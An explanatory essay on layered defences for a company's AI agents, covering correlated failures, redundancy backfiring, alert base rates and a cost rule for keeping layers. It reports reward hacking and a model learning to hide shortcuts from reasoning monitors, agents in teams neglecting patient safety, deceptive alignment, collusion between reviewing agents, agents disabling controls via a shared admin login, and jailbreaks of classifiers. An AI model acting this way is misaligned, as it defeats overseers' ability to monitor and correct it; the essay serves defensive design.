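When nobody can predict an attack, defenders can put several controls in its way and hope that one of them works. Engineers call this defence in depth and use it routinely in nuclear plants and aircraft. It works much better if the controls fail independently. OpenAI named this as a lesson of the Hugging Face breach. A layer that fails on the same attacks as the others adds almost no protection, even if it performs well in its own tests.

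### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, independently of one another. An attack then gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and a fourth such layer would lower this to 0.01%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, which would all fail together once in ten billion attempts. If the ten instead always failed together, the chance of failure would be 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

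Most real systems are somewhere in between. Reliability engineers describe them with the beta-factor model, which splits each layer's failures into those with a cause shared by all the layers and those specific to that layer. The shared fraction is called β. According to PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model*, this is the most basic model of common-cause failure, and it assumes that every component fails when the shared cause occurs.

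If each layer misses a share *q* of attacks, and a fraction β of those misses have causes common to all the layers, then the shared causes let through β*q* of attacks. Each layer also misses (1 − β)*q* for reasons of its own, so about β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ of attacks get past *n* layers. With *q* at 10% and β at 20%, shared causes let through 2% of attacks, and each layer misses another 8% on its own.

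| Layers | Attacks let through if no failures are shared | Attacks let through if a fifth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02 + 0.08² = 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.02 + 0.08³ = 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.02 + 0.08⁴ = 2.00% |

The fourth layer stops only about one more attack in 2,000. If the team instead kept three layers and halved the shared fraction to a tenth, about 1.07% of attacks would get through (0.01 + 0.09³), roughly half as many as before.

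In some industries, engineers can estimate β from records. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) did so from operational experience in the petroleum industry in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on nuclear safety, warns that analysts who leave out dependent failures will grossly underestimate risk. The NRC has also worried about the opposite error, overestimating how often similar components fail together. The one-fifth in the table is only an illustration, since the company has no such records for controls on AI agents.

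Like the red-teaming estimates, the table gives little information about an attacker who adapts. An agent that works out which 2% of attacks get past every layer can use those and avoid the rest.

### Programs written separately with the same mistakes

Layers are not necessarily independent just because different people built them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence for software in 1986. Some engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately, running them side by side and taking a majority vote. The calculated benefits depended on the versions failing independently.

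For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

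Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times in the million. That happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight versions failed at once. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, far more than chance could explain, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently.

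Version 8 failed 323 tests, and version 20, written at the other university, failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test. Version 22 was the least reliable program in the experiment, with 9,656 failures, but it failed only 36 of the tests that version 8 failed. It would therefore have been a much better backup for version 8 than version 20, even though version 20 failed a tenth as often.

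Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot to check for 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

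They tested only one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience. They concluded that calculations based on independence can overstate the benefit of separate versions, not that separate versions are useless. Writing several versions has become more attractive now that language models write code cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. But if one model writes all the versions, they could easily share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

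### Choosing layers against an intelligent attacker

A student's mistake with cosines matters only when an unusual input arrives, but an attacker may look for such inputs. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) consider security engineers' common objection that anyone who can defeat one copy of a defence can defeat two. They reply that this depends on the attack, and give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses.

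The servers are in different parts of the world, so a fire will disable only one, and physically destroying them all takes about 13 times the effort of destroying one. The same is true of guessing a separate good password for each. But if all 13 run software with the same hidden flaw, the extra servers hardly slow the attacker down. And if corrupting one server is enough to mislead the whole set, having 13 gives the attacker more places to try.

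Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for the chance that two detectors both miss an attack. It is the product of their individual miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how much they tend to miss the same attacks. The covariance can be negative, so two detectors with complementary weaknesses can miss fewer attacks together than two independent detectors with the same miss rates.

For example, suppose half the attacks on the company arrive by email and half through shared files, and each detector it could use misses 10% of attacks overall. Detector A misses 18% of the email attacks and 2% of the file attacks. The company can add detector B, which has the same miss rates, or detector C, which has them reversed. Suppose also that the detectors' misses are independent within each type of attack.

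| | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Email attacks that both miss | 18% × 18% = 3.24% | 18% × 2% = 0.36% |
| File attacks that both miss | 2% × 2% = 0.04% | 2% × 18% = 0.36% |
| Average for an even mix | 1.64% | 0.36% |
| If the attacker uses only the weaker route | 3.24% | 0.36% |

B and C have identical overall scores, so a buyer who saw only those scores would have no reason to prefer C. The difference between pairing A with B and pairing A with C also grows when the attacker chooses the route, so a test that averages over a fixed mix of attacks can be misleading. However much the detectors' misses overlap within each attack type, A and C together would miss at most 2%, while A and B could miss 10%.

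Littlewood and Strigini therefore want testers to report results for each category of attack instead of one average. They accept that the estimates will be rough, and that statistics will be of very little help with a one-off attack by a hostile government.

### Alignment techniques that fail together

If the developer's training has made an agent unwilling to do harm, that is also a layer of the company's defence. Developers often combine several training techniques, and Dung and Mai ask whether such techniques fail for the same reasons. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail, and judge each of the 49 combinations by argument, without running experiments of their own.

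Three of the techniques fit easily into the way developers already train models. In one, people rate the model's answers. In another, a second model rates them using written principles. The third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
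- Narrow training on something like insecure code makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Stacking these three techniques would therefore leave the developer exposed to all five conditions. The other techniques are more varied. In debate, two models argue before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending, but the debaters could collude. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns a model uses for concepts such as honesty. It involves no second model to collude with, but an already deceptive model might be able to evade it. Dung and Mai think the two together would cover almost every condition, though their table shows both exposed to behaviour that fails to carry over to new situations. They say nobody yet knows whether debate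 works in practice.

These results depend heavily on judgement. A mark in the table means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition, so a 1% chance and a 90% chance get the same mark, and nobody could calculate β from the table. Some marks also conflict with the text. For example, the table lists no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which a human breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker models, but Dung and Mai write that the technique may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it. The analysis is more useful as a list of shared weaknesses to test for than as an estimate of how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap.

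They leave monitoring and other outside measures out of the comparison, but consider them promising additions because they are so different.

### How extra protection can backfire

An extra layer may also reduce security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways this might happen: a new component can make everything fail at once, each person may leave the work to others, and extra protection may encourage bolder behaviour.

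Sagan's example of shared failure, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is an aircraft that can fly on one engine. An extra engine provides a spare, but it could also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing on a flight, far higher than in reality, a plane with one engine would crash on 10% of flights, a plane with two on 8.2%, and a plane with three on 11.5%.

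A monitoring program with administrator rights on every machine could weaken security, because an agent that takes it over can switch off the other controls. Adding guards can also create risk, because each new guard is one more person who might help a thief. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*. If a company has one AI agent review another, the reviewer might likewise help the agent it is supposed to check.

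People may also do less when they know somebody else is on duty. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much Sagan's conclusion depends on the size of this effect. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with models in which each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

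| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are worthless. Bunn thought the proportional models more plausible, since many sites use large guard forces. He also described benefits that Sagan had left out. Guards who think they can win are less likely to run away, and a site with a bigger force can require that nobody does a critical job alone. No public data showed which curve was right, so Bunn suggested collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into real sites.

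Sagan's example of bolder behaviour is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Two rubber seals (O-rings) protected a joint in the rocket booster. The night before the launch, engineers worried that the cold would stop the main seal from working properly, and four senior managers at the company that made the booster supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold stiffened both seals, so the backup couldn't cover the risk they had accepted. Pruners worry that managers will show the same misplaced confidence when they widen the access of agents that seem well guarded.

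Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overstated the dangers of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failure made security fall as guards were added. Leaving work to others wasted effort and made shared failure worse. Bolder behaviour did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system vulnerable to a shared failure. The simulation was built mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow if they were true but can't show that they are.

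### Whether AI agents leave the work to others

An experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, both were told to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

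The agents had to choose between safety and cost because nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. The average cost was therefore at least $1,445 per patient, at $4,000 for each one treated and $500 for each one sent home.

Teams chose less safely than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or a team's results on one other task.

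Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to see whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the job, even when they saw a problem that a single agent would have fixed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap fell to 4 points when the researchers compared runs with similar testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of it. The link was weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

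The researchers also tried adding a layer of review, in which dedicated reviewers, the other programmers or the manager, depending on the version, had to approve each piece of work. None reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer responsible for overall safety, with authority to change anyone's work, helped much more, especially if the manager also wrote a document setting out what safety required.

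This partly supports Sagan's worry about people leaving work to others. His guards all have the same job, whereas the programmers had separate parts of one job, and sticking to an assigned part is often what a developer wants. The reviews are closer to his case. They didn't reliably help, but the study doesn't show that reviewers make other agents careless. All the models came from Anthropic. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which might have affected what it found, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

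Before paying for a second reviewer, the company can make one agent or employee responsible for checking the finished work and give them the power to stop it.

### Testing a generic control for shared failure

A generic control is worth adding if it stops attacks that get past everything else. The team can learn a good deal about this without naming an attack, by listing what each control depends on and then breaking those things one at a time on a copy of the system. An invented set of results might look like this:

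| Control | The language model behind the controls misjudges messages | An agent gets the shared administrator login | The log server stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Monitor on agents' messages | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Daily computing cap | Works | Fails | Works |
| Spending limit held by the cloud provider under a separate login | Works | Works | Works |

Here the monitor fails whenever the mail filter does, so it doesn't provide a second chance to catch what the filter misses. The team could run it on a different model, change the login it uses, or replace it with a control that doesn't read messages. The computing cap does better than the monitor, but anyone with the administrator login can remove it. The spending limit keeps working in all three cases.

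A control can pass every such test and still be nearly useless. The spending limit doesn't stop an agent from leaking one document, because that takes hardly any computing. The team also needs to know how often each layer stops attacks that the others miss. It can measure this by trying the monitor on test attacks that got past the mail filter. If the filter and the monitor each miss 10% of all test attacks, but the monitor misses 40% of the ones the filter missed, then 4% get past both, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. In the earlier example with a fifth of failures shared, a second layer would miss about 26% of what the first had missed.

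These tests use known attacks, but they can justify a control whose value doesn't depend on any one attack. They also partly address the pruners' complaint that nobody can show a generic control to be useless. If the monitor fails every time the filter fails, the company has a good reason to remove or rebuild the monitor.

### Measurements that would settle the question

In the most useful experiment, skilled testers would receive a full description of all the layers and try to achieve a harmful outcome by any route. The organisers would secretly switch off one randomly chosen layer on some copies of the system. If testers succeed as often with the layer as without it, the layer adds little protection against people who adapt. The organisers would need about 430 independent attempts with the layer and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 10% to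 5%. They should repeat the experiment with AI agents as the attackers, since agents may find different gaps.

A separate experiment could test whether reviewers leave the checking to others. Researchers would give an AI reviewer the same flawed work many times, telling it in some runs that nobody else will check and in others that one or five more reviewers will. If it finds fewer flaws when it expects help, Sagan's mechanism applies to that model, and researchers could see which of Bunn's curves best fits the results. The same test would work on human staff.

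The company could check for bolder behaviour by recording what its agents are allowed to do before and after each new control. If managers keep widening the agents' access after adding monitors, the company should count the extra access as part of the monitors' effect.

No experiment of a practical size can establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, makes this argument about software on which lives depend. If three layers each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a million will get past all three. The team couldn't run the three million clean trials needed to confirm that rate, just as it couldn't for the mail filter. For an outcome as serious as losing every backup, the company would do better to find a physical reason why the layers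 can't fail together, such as keeping one copy on a disk that no agent can reach, even with a stolen login.

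## What a layer costs

A backup disk kept offline is a cheap layer, but somebody has to connect it every week to copy the files, and an agent might reach it during those few minutes. Most controls have drawbacks like this besides their price. A control can cause an accident, give an attacker a new way in, take up the attention of the people who watch it, or weaken another control. The company needs a rough figure for each drawback before it can tell whether a layer is worth having.

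### A safety plate that blocked the coolant

Sagan's example of an extra aircraft engine used assumed numbers, but the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor in Michigan is a real case. Liquid sodium cooled its core. Late in the design, somebody pointed out that if the core melted, the molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. Engineers added sloping guides to spread the fuel out and covered them with thin plates of zirconium, which has a high melting point (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*).

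Two of the six plates came loose, and the sodium carried them upwards. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that they cut off about 97% of the coolant to two fuel assemblies. In October 1966, roughly 40% of one assembly and 25% of the other melted. According to the NRC's *Fermi*, there was no abnormal release to the environment, but the reactor did not restart for three years and nine months. Engineers had added the plates in case of a complete loss of coolant flow, an accident they later concluded was impossible.

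The plates would have passed the pruners' test, because they answered a threat specific enough to test. But people could name the threat without knowing how likely it was or what the plates would do if they failed. Lochbaum thinks the accident could have been avoided if the design reviewers had asked what would happen if a plate broke loose. The company could add that question to its tracing table with almost no effort. For the computing cap, one answer is that it might stop an agent halfway through updating the suppliers' records, leaving some invoices pointing to old bank accounts.

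Fermi 1 is no guide to how often safety additions cause accidents, because famous failures are a biased sample.

### An update that crashed 8.5 million machines

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that included descriptions of malware, and their Windows machines began to crash. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) gives Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. In a statement reported in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*, Microsoft said the damage was still widespread because many firms that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

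No attacker was involved. All these machines ran the same product, so one mistake reached them all at once. The company would have the same problem if one monitoring program watched all two hundred of its agents and could halt them.

It could reduce the risk by sending each update to ten agents' machines first and waiting an hour. A faulty update would then stop 5% of the agents instead of all of them. The other 190 machines would go without the latest protection for that hour, which might not be worth it if an attack is already spreading. The outage doesn't show that CrowdStrike's customers would have been better off without the software, because that depends on how many attacks it had stopped.

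### Security products as a way in

Attackers often go after security controls instead of the data behind them, according to Microsoft's *How InfoSec Security Controls Create Vulnerability*. A program that scans a network for weaknesses may log in to every machine with a single administrator account, which the article calls a "god account". One team may operate the scanner, another may install its updates, and a third may maintain the operators' computers. Anyone who breaks into one of these teams' machines may be able to take over the scanner and then everything it scans. Microsoft recommends making a threat model for each control, and then for whatever protects it.

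Some security products have weakened the connections they inspect. When a browser opens a secure web page, it agrees on a method of encryption with the website and checks that it has reached the right site. An antivirus program or network filter that looks for malware in this traffic has to split the connection in two. It decrypts what arrives, inspects it and encrypts it again before sending it on. The browser can check only its own connection to the product, so if the product accepts weak encryption on its connection to the website, the user may see no warning.

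Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, found a way for websites to detect this. Each browser states its name and sets up encryption in a characteristic way, so a visitor that identifies itself as Firefox but sets up encryption differently is probably an inspection product. Bursztein, one of the researchers, reports in *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception* that products intercepted between 4% and 10% of encrypted web traffic and usually weakened its encryption. The journalist Hanno Böck had looked at three popular antivirus suites in 2015, and all three lowered the security of connections, according to TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*.

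These findings are strong evidence that the harm is common, though the products have probably changed since. The findings don't measure how much malware the inspection stopped, so they can't show whether it did more harm than good.

The company's monitor on agents' messages is in a similar position, because it has to read everything. The team could send it copies of the messages instead of routing the originals through it. An attacker who took over the monitor could then read the messages but not change them. But a monitor that sees only copies can't stop a message before it leaves.

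### A thousand false alerts for ten real ones

Suppose the two hundred agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff need 84 hours a day to check them all, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

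Most people who hear "99%" expect a much better result because they forget how rare harmful actions are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyzes this problem for programs that watch computer networks for intruders. Its example network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector never missed an attack. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001%.

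The same calculation for the company's agents shows that reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few harmful actions:

| Harmful actions caught | False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

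The monitor in the last row misses three harmful actions a day, but staff can properly check all 17 of its alerts. Whether it is better than the monitor in the first row depends on how bad the three missed actions are and on what people do when nearly every alert is false. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm if half its warnings are false. The workers at Fermi 1 also distrusted their instruments. Two months before the fuel melted, sodium was leaving some assemblies at temperatures 40% to 47% higher than elsewhere in the core. They suspected faulty sensors and moved the fuel around to check, but the readings were right.

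How much staff attention another layer takes depends on how the team connects it. If a second monitor with the same error rates watches all the actions and sends its own alerts, staff may get up to 2,000 false alerts a day and at most one extra real alert every ten days. If it checks only the first monitor's alerts, it can save attention. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alerts and passes on 99% of the real ones. Staff then get about ten of each a day. This works only if the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. But staff won't be alerted to a harmful action if either monitor misses it.

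Requests for exceptions to the computing cap have the same problem. If one request in 2,000 comes from an agent doing something harmful, an employee who has already approved a thousand harmless ones is unlikely to examine it closely.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A layer can also make another layer less effective. When developers train a model by giving it points for good results, it may learn shortcuts that earn the points without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. Two possible controls are penalising shortcuts during training and monitoring the model's written reasoning, which often describes them.

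In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a case at Google in which the first control damaged the second. In a small training run, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its results. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in Cheng's *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Over the course of training:

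- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A team that looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well. But a monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have missed 11% of shortcuts at the start and 36% at the end. If shortcuts became more common at the same rate as the signs of them, the number it missed roughly quadrupled.

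In a comparable Google run, where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Still, it is one small run that was not part of any production model, and it counted signs of shortcuts rather than the shortcuts themselves. A larger model might react more or less strongly.

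The loss could be serious, because OpenAI thinks that safeguards including monitors that read agents' reasoning would have warned of the Hugging Face breach. A company that buys its models can't control how the developer trains them, but it can ask whether anyone has trained the model on the reasoning the company's monitor reads. When it adds a control, it should also measure the effect on its other controls, not just on the new control's target.

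### A filter that became much cheaper

Anthropic has published the costs of one AI control, its Constitutional Classifiers, in unusual detail. These models read users' requests and Claude's answers, and block material that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They learn from artificial examples, which another model writes using a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic calls a constitution.

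In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and about 183 people took an active part. In more than 3,000 hours, by their estimate, nobody found a jailbreak that got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let the model keep writing briefly after the filter had flagged its answer. The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

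An improved version used smaller models and a much longer list of permitted topics. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would be about 19. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so the best evidence of strength comes from a different system than the one with these modest increases in computing costs and refusals. In February 2025, 339 people took part in Anthropic's week-long public challenge to attack a demonstration version, and one entry succeeded with a universal jailbreak.

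A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate filters for questions and answers with one that reads both together, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise but takes more computation. They then had a smaller model screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller model with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers Claude already produced while writing its answer. In an example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, or short piece of text, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model.

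| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for questions and answers | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation Claude Opus 4 requires. Anthropic also reports that wrongful refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, but the 0.38% comes from the small sample in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that, refusals fell by about a third, a smaller saving than the one in computing.

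The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the earlier one is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system. If the two systems were equally easy to break and every attempt were independent, the final one would still do this well about 15% of the time by chance. Testers outside the reward programme, working hard with automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the version that used a small model and then a larger one.

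The averages also obscure which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate model did. A chemist might therefore find the filter a nuisance while most users never notice it.

Part of the improvement came from choosing layers that make different mistakes. The probe's judgements matched the separate model's less closely than two separate models' judgements matched each other. Pairing the probe with one separate model stopped more attacks than pairing two separate models, and cost less.

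Anthropic's engineers knew what the filter was for, so they could measure each change and keep the ones that helped, whereas forced password changes went decades without such a test. Anyone who rejected the filter in early 2025 because it needed too much computing power would have had to reconsider within a year, so a company should put a date on its cost estimates as well as its threat list.

### A break-even rule

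All these costs can go into one rule. The company should keep a layer if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C* + *H*

Here *p* is the yearly chance that an unlisted attack reaches the layer, *q* is the chance that the layer stops it, and *L* is the loss if nothing stops it. *C* is the yearly cost of running the layer, including staff time, and *H* is the harm the layer is expected to cause in a year.

Suppose the company considers a monitor with *p* at 2%, *q* at 10% and *L* at $500 million. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.10 × $500 million, or $1.0 million a year. Software and reviewers cost $0.6 million. The team also estimates a 1% yearly chance that the monitor halts the whole business, at a cost of $30 million, and a 1 in 2,500 chance that it lets in an attack that costs the full $500 million. *H* is therefore $0.3 million plus $0.2 million, or $0.5 million. The total cost of $1.1 million exceeds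 the expected benefit, so the company should do without the monitor.

If *q* is 20% instead, the benefit doubles to $2.0 million and the company should buy the layer. The decision changes at a *q* of 11%, and few teams could tell 10% from 11%. The team should base *q* only on test attacks that got past the other layers.

*H* should include any damage a layer does to other layers. If adding the monitor makes another layer five percentage points less likely to stop the same attacks, the expected loss rises by 0.02 × 0.05 × $500 million, or $0.5 million a year. That would double *H*, and the monitor would need a *q* of 16% to break even.

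Cheap layers meet the rule much more easily. If the computing cap costs $50,000 a year in staff time and delayed jobs, then with the same *p* and *L* it pays for itself if it stops one unlisted attack in 200. But a *q* this small is hard to distinguish from zero, because the team would have to try about 600 different attacks that get past everything else to have a 95% chance of seeing the cap stop even one. The test of a program running outside the sandbox is more useful, because it could show that the cap doesn't work at all against a whole group of attacks.

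### When nobody knows how likely the attack is

The team can test *q* and make a reasonable estimate of *C*, but *p* is the chance of something that nobody has listed. It can still turn the rule around and work out how large *p* would have to be for the monitor to pay for itself:

| Chance that the monitor stops the attack (*q*) | Yearly chance of an attack needed to break even (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4% |
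| 10% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.44% |

Discussing whether *p* is above 2.2% is easier than picking a number from nothing. A 2.2% yearly chance means about two such attacks a year among a hundred similar companies, so shared incident records would help estimate *p*. If a hundred companies ran similar agents for two years without such an attack, the 3/*n* rule would put *p* below 1.5%, and a monitor with a *q* of 10% would fail the test. But that figure could be far too low for later, more capable agents, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

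People may also disagree so much about *p* that an average is misleading. Suppose half the team thinks *p* is 0.2% and the other half thinks it is 20%. The monitor's benefit is $0.1 million a year if the first half is right and $10 million if the second is. The average is about $5 million, so the monitor passes easily, even though half the team considers it a waste of money. Pruners will object that anyone can justify a favourite control by suggesting a high enough value of *p*, and the formula does nothing to prevent this.

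The company can rank layers that face the same attacks without knowing *p*. Suppose a spending limit stops 4% of them and costs $40,000 a year, including any harm it causes, while the monitor stops 10% and costs $1.1 million. Each percentage point costs $10,000 with the spending limit and $110,000 with the monitor, so the spending limit is the better first purchase. After buying it, the team should measure the monitor's *q* again, because the two may stop some of the same attacks. When to stop buying layers still depends on *p*.

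### When the loss is permanent

The rule treats a 2% annual chance of losing $500 million as equal to a certain loss of $10 million a year. That is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of customers, because its good and bad years average out. But a company bankrupted by one such loss has no later good years to offset it. Such a company may also be tempted to set *L* at its own value and ignore what customers and the public would lose.

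Setting *L* to infinity for the worst outcomes doesn't help. Any layer with the slightest chance of preventing the loss would then pass, whatever it cost, unless it also had a slight chance of causing an equally permanent loss. Then both sides of the rule would be infinite, and the rule would give no answer.

The company has a reason to wait before removing a layer, because it can't reverse the loss if it removes the layer and the attack comes. Keeping the monitor from the first example for another year costs an expected $0.1 million more than it saves, and the company can still remove it next year. Waiting is worth the money only if somebody will learn something in the meantime, for example by finishing a test of *q*. Without a plan to learn more, the company could put off the decision indefinitely.

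The permanence of a loss is a weaker reason to add layers that seldom work. If the chance of such an attack is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 45%. A layer that stops a tenth of these attacks lowers the chance of a loss over that period to about 42%.

For outcomes it could never recover from, the company could set a ceiling on the yearly risk and look for the cheapest set of layers that stays below it. Suppose it accepts a 0.1% yearly chance of losing every backup. If the yearly chance of an unlisted attack on the backups is 2%, the layers together must stop 95% of such attacks. If the chance could be as high as 20%, they must stop 99.5%. A collection of monitors that each catch a tenth of attacks is unlikely to reach either figure, but a disk kept disconnected in a locked cupboard for nearly the whole week might reach both.
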